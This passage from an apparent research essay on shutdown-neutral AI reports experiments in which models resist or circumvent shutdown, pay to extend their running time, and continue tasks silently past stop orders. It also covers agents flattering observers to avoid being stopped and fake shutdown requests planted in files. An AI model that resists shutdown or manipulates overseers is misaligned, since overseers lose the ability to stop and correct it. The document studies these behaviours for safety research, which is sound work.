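For complicated tasks, designers may not know the best possible result at each length. To see how much this matters, the researchers stopped dividing by *m* and varied the value of one of two coins. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. But an agent can score 0.5 while choosing the rarer length only 11% of the time. Thornley and colleagues think this would still be good enough, because an agent that is willing to choose between lengths at random with unequal odds has no good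 reason to give anything up to make those odds more unequal.

### Paying to postpone shutdown

Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks with DReST and tested them on gridworlds not used in training. With two standard learning algorithms, the agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, while agents trained on an ordinary reward scored zero. The DReST agents were also 11% and 17% more useful in the new gridworlds, although the ordinary agents did better in the training ones. The researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from overfitting to the training gridworlds.

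They also fine-tuned four language models on written choices between definite shutdown times. They then let the models give up quality at every run length to change the odds of each, an option that the training hadn't included. In one example, a model is summarising a legal case. It has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with a summary that scores 3, and a 35% chance of a later one, with a summary that scores 9. By writing a script that manages its own running time, it can raise the chance of the later shutdown to 75%, but the scores fall to 1 and 7. An ordinary maximiser writes the script because the expected score rises from 5.1 to 5.5. A neutral agent doesn't, because it would lose 2 points at each run length.

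The table shows the share of answers in which each model paid to influence its shutdown time. In the low-gain test, paying raised the expected score by at most 0.6.

| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, DReST | Low-gain test, ordinary reward | Low-gain test, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
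| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

DReST made all four models less willing to pay, but on the main test they still paid about two thirds of the time or more.

The training rewards random choices, but a general increase in randomness probably does not fully explain the results. It could pull the shares towards 50% but not below it, and Qwen's fell to 44.6% on the low-gain test. The models also kept choosing sensibly in other cases. They influenced shutdown at least 95% of the time when doing so improved the result at some length and worsened it at none, and at most 8% of the time when it lowered both the expected score and the score at each length. Cullen and colleagues randomised the order of the options in these tests after finding that the order had partly driven their earlier language-model results.

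This is evidence that training can make a model more neutral. It is not a test of updating, because the prompts state the odds of each shutdown time, so the models never have to infer them from how their overseers behave.

### Shutdown notices in the middle of a task

In other experiments, researchers give a model a task and then tell it that shutdown is coming. Thorstad describes one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) had thirteen leading models solve maths problems, running a command to get each new problem. Partway through, the models received a notice that the next use of the command would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown and answered more problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72%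 for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt stated that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

The reply that Thorstad cites came from a team at Google DeepMind, which found that three models stopped resisting once they were told exactly how to comply. Complying meant continuing to run the command. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ran the command straight away only 7% of the time when its instructions didn't mention shutdown. That rose to 84% when the team told it to allow shutdown, and to 100% when the team told it that shutdown took priority and how to comply. It still complied every time when told it would be wiped and replaced. Its written reasoning often raised the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle.

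These results suggest that the models were trying to finish an assigned task, not that they valued their own survival. But an agent that avoids shutdown to finish its task is following the same logic as the paperclip maker that resists because a longer run makes more paperclips. A clear instruction can override that logic, but we can't infer from this what a model would do about a shutdown that its instructions don't cover.

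The shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues used six requests that roughly separate evidence about timing from evidence about stakes. One said that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the changes, so there was no point in finishing. Models disobeyed this request least often in all three sets of tasks. In recorded sessions with real developers, they disobeyed it 0.3% of the time, compared with 2.7% for a plain order to stop. Another request said that the model had used 95% of its token budget and had to stop. Moonshot's Kimi K3 responded that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". It treated the order to stop as evidence of how much time it had left and changed its plan accordingly. However, the requests also differ in wording and tone, so we can't conclude from this comparison that stakes and timing caused the difference.

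In the developer sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. In most of the non-compliant responses in the two benchmark sets, the model issued the next command for the task without explicitly refusing or asking for a delay. Overseers who watched only for refusals would have missed these responses.

Models that stop readily can also be easy to fool. Biyani and colleagues hid 32 fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read while working, and gave them no way to check who had sent the requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of them, Fable 5 for one and Qwen 3.8 27B for none. An agent that updated its length weights on such messages would have a similar weakness, because anyone who could edit its files could change how it planned.

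These tests start when the request arrives, so Biyani and colleagues suggest that future tests give agents some influence over whether and when it comes.

### Agents that learn from being stopped

In a study from 2022, agents could influence when an observer stopped them, and learned to do so. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model an observer who watches an agent and can end its run, such as a passenger who takes over from a self-driving car. Each action has a hidden cost to the observer, and the costs add up over the run. At each step, the chance that the observer stops the agent is

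P(stop) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − total cost so far))

where *b* sets how patient the observer is. With *b* = 3, the chance is about 5% at a total cost of zero and 50% at a total cost of 3. The agent sees only whether the observer stops it. It estimates the hidden costs from that, learning from every step at which nothing happens as well as from the stops. It then gives less weight to future rewards that it expects to be stopped before collecting. Where it is unsure of a cost, it assumes a low one, which encourages it to find out what the observer will tolerate.

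Tennenholtz and colleagues tested a method for learning when an observer is likely to stop an agent, using a driving game, some simplified Atari games, and stopping decisions by real people. The method did considerably better than alternatives such as directly penalizing the agent for being stopped. This supports updating, since the agents learned what bothered an observer without anyone specifying it.

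The model does not distinguish between driving better and pleasing the observer in some other way. It allows negative costs, which offset earlier mistakes, and both good driving and flattery could have them. With *b* = 3, an agent at a total cost of 3 could lower its chance of being stopped from 50% to 5% with a compliment that has a cost of −3.

Agents can also avoid being stopped by staying out of situations where a stop might occur. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained a simulated spacecraft to land under a supervisor who pressed an emergency stop if it descended too fast near the ground. Under an existing method that rewards agents only for avoiding such stops, the craft learned to stay away from the ground, because the stops gave no indication that it was supposed to land. It learned to land under their own method, which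 also keeps the agent close to an earlier policy that is partly competent at the task.

In both experiments, stopping affects the agents through what they learn to expect or through a penalty. Neither experiment gives an agent length weights that could stay fixed while its beliefs changed, so the results can't be used to compare the rules for updating those weights.

### A test of the four rules

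The report case could be a training environment for that comparison. The agent sends its report to a simulated overseer. The simulator then runs both a short and a long continuation from that point and rewards the agent with an average of their values, weighted by the rule under test after the overseer reacts. For fractional updating, the experimenters choose *k*, the fraction of the full change to apply. For counterfactual updating, the simulator fixes in advance how each overseer would react to an honest report and uses that reaction to set the weights, whichever report the agent sends.

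Experimenters could vary how much value the agent loses by flattering and record the largest loss at which it still flatters. They could also run each rule on Exploit or Invest, with an honest announcement that is right 90% of the time, to see how much useful evidence the agent ignores. Agents that learned their rule perfectly would give these results:

| Rule | Largest loss at which flattery still pays | Average earnings in Exploit or Invest |
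|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 0 | $1.50 |
| Fractional, *k* = 0.25 | 0.16 | $1.50 |
| Fractional, *k* = 0.5 | 0.32 | $1.85 |
| Full updating | 0.64 | $1.85 |
| Counterfactual, honest default | 0 | $1.85 |

An ordinary maximiser, rewarded over its actual run, would be a useful control. If the overseer's reaction determines the length of the run, the maximiser should flatter the overseer at any loss below 0.64, like the fully updating agent. If a contract sets the length instead, the maximiser should stop flattering, while the fully updating agent should continue. This comparison would distinguish agents that manipulate overseers to run for longer from agents that do it only to raise their own weights.

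The counterfactual result in the table is the least secure, because the simulator gives the agent information that real agents would have to estimate: how each overseer would have reacted to honesty. A harder version would hide this and make the agent estimate it from past runs. An agent that chose whichever estimate favoured a long run would gain up to 0.16 by flattering. The usual loss of 0.2 would outweigh that gain, so the agent would still be honest and the fault wouldn't show. Experimenters should therefore also try a loss of 0.1.

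It would be worth testing more than one learning algorithm, because Thornley and colleagues cite an earlier gridworld experiment in which one standard algorithm learned to allow shutdown and another learned to resist it. Experiments in simple gridworlds may do little more than confirm what can already be calculated, so a language model would be a stronger test. Experimenters could fine-tune it under each rule on one kind of report, then give it a different kind of work and have independent graders check its reports to overseers against the facts. DReST carried over only partly from definite shutdown times to uncertain ones, so a model that learned to be honest in its training reports might still flatter its overseers elsewhere.
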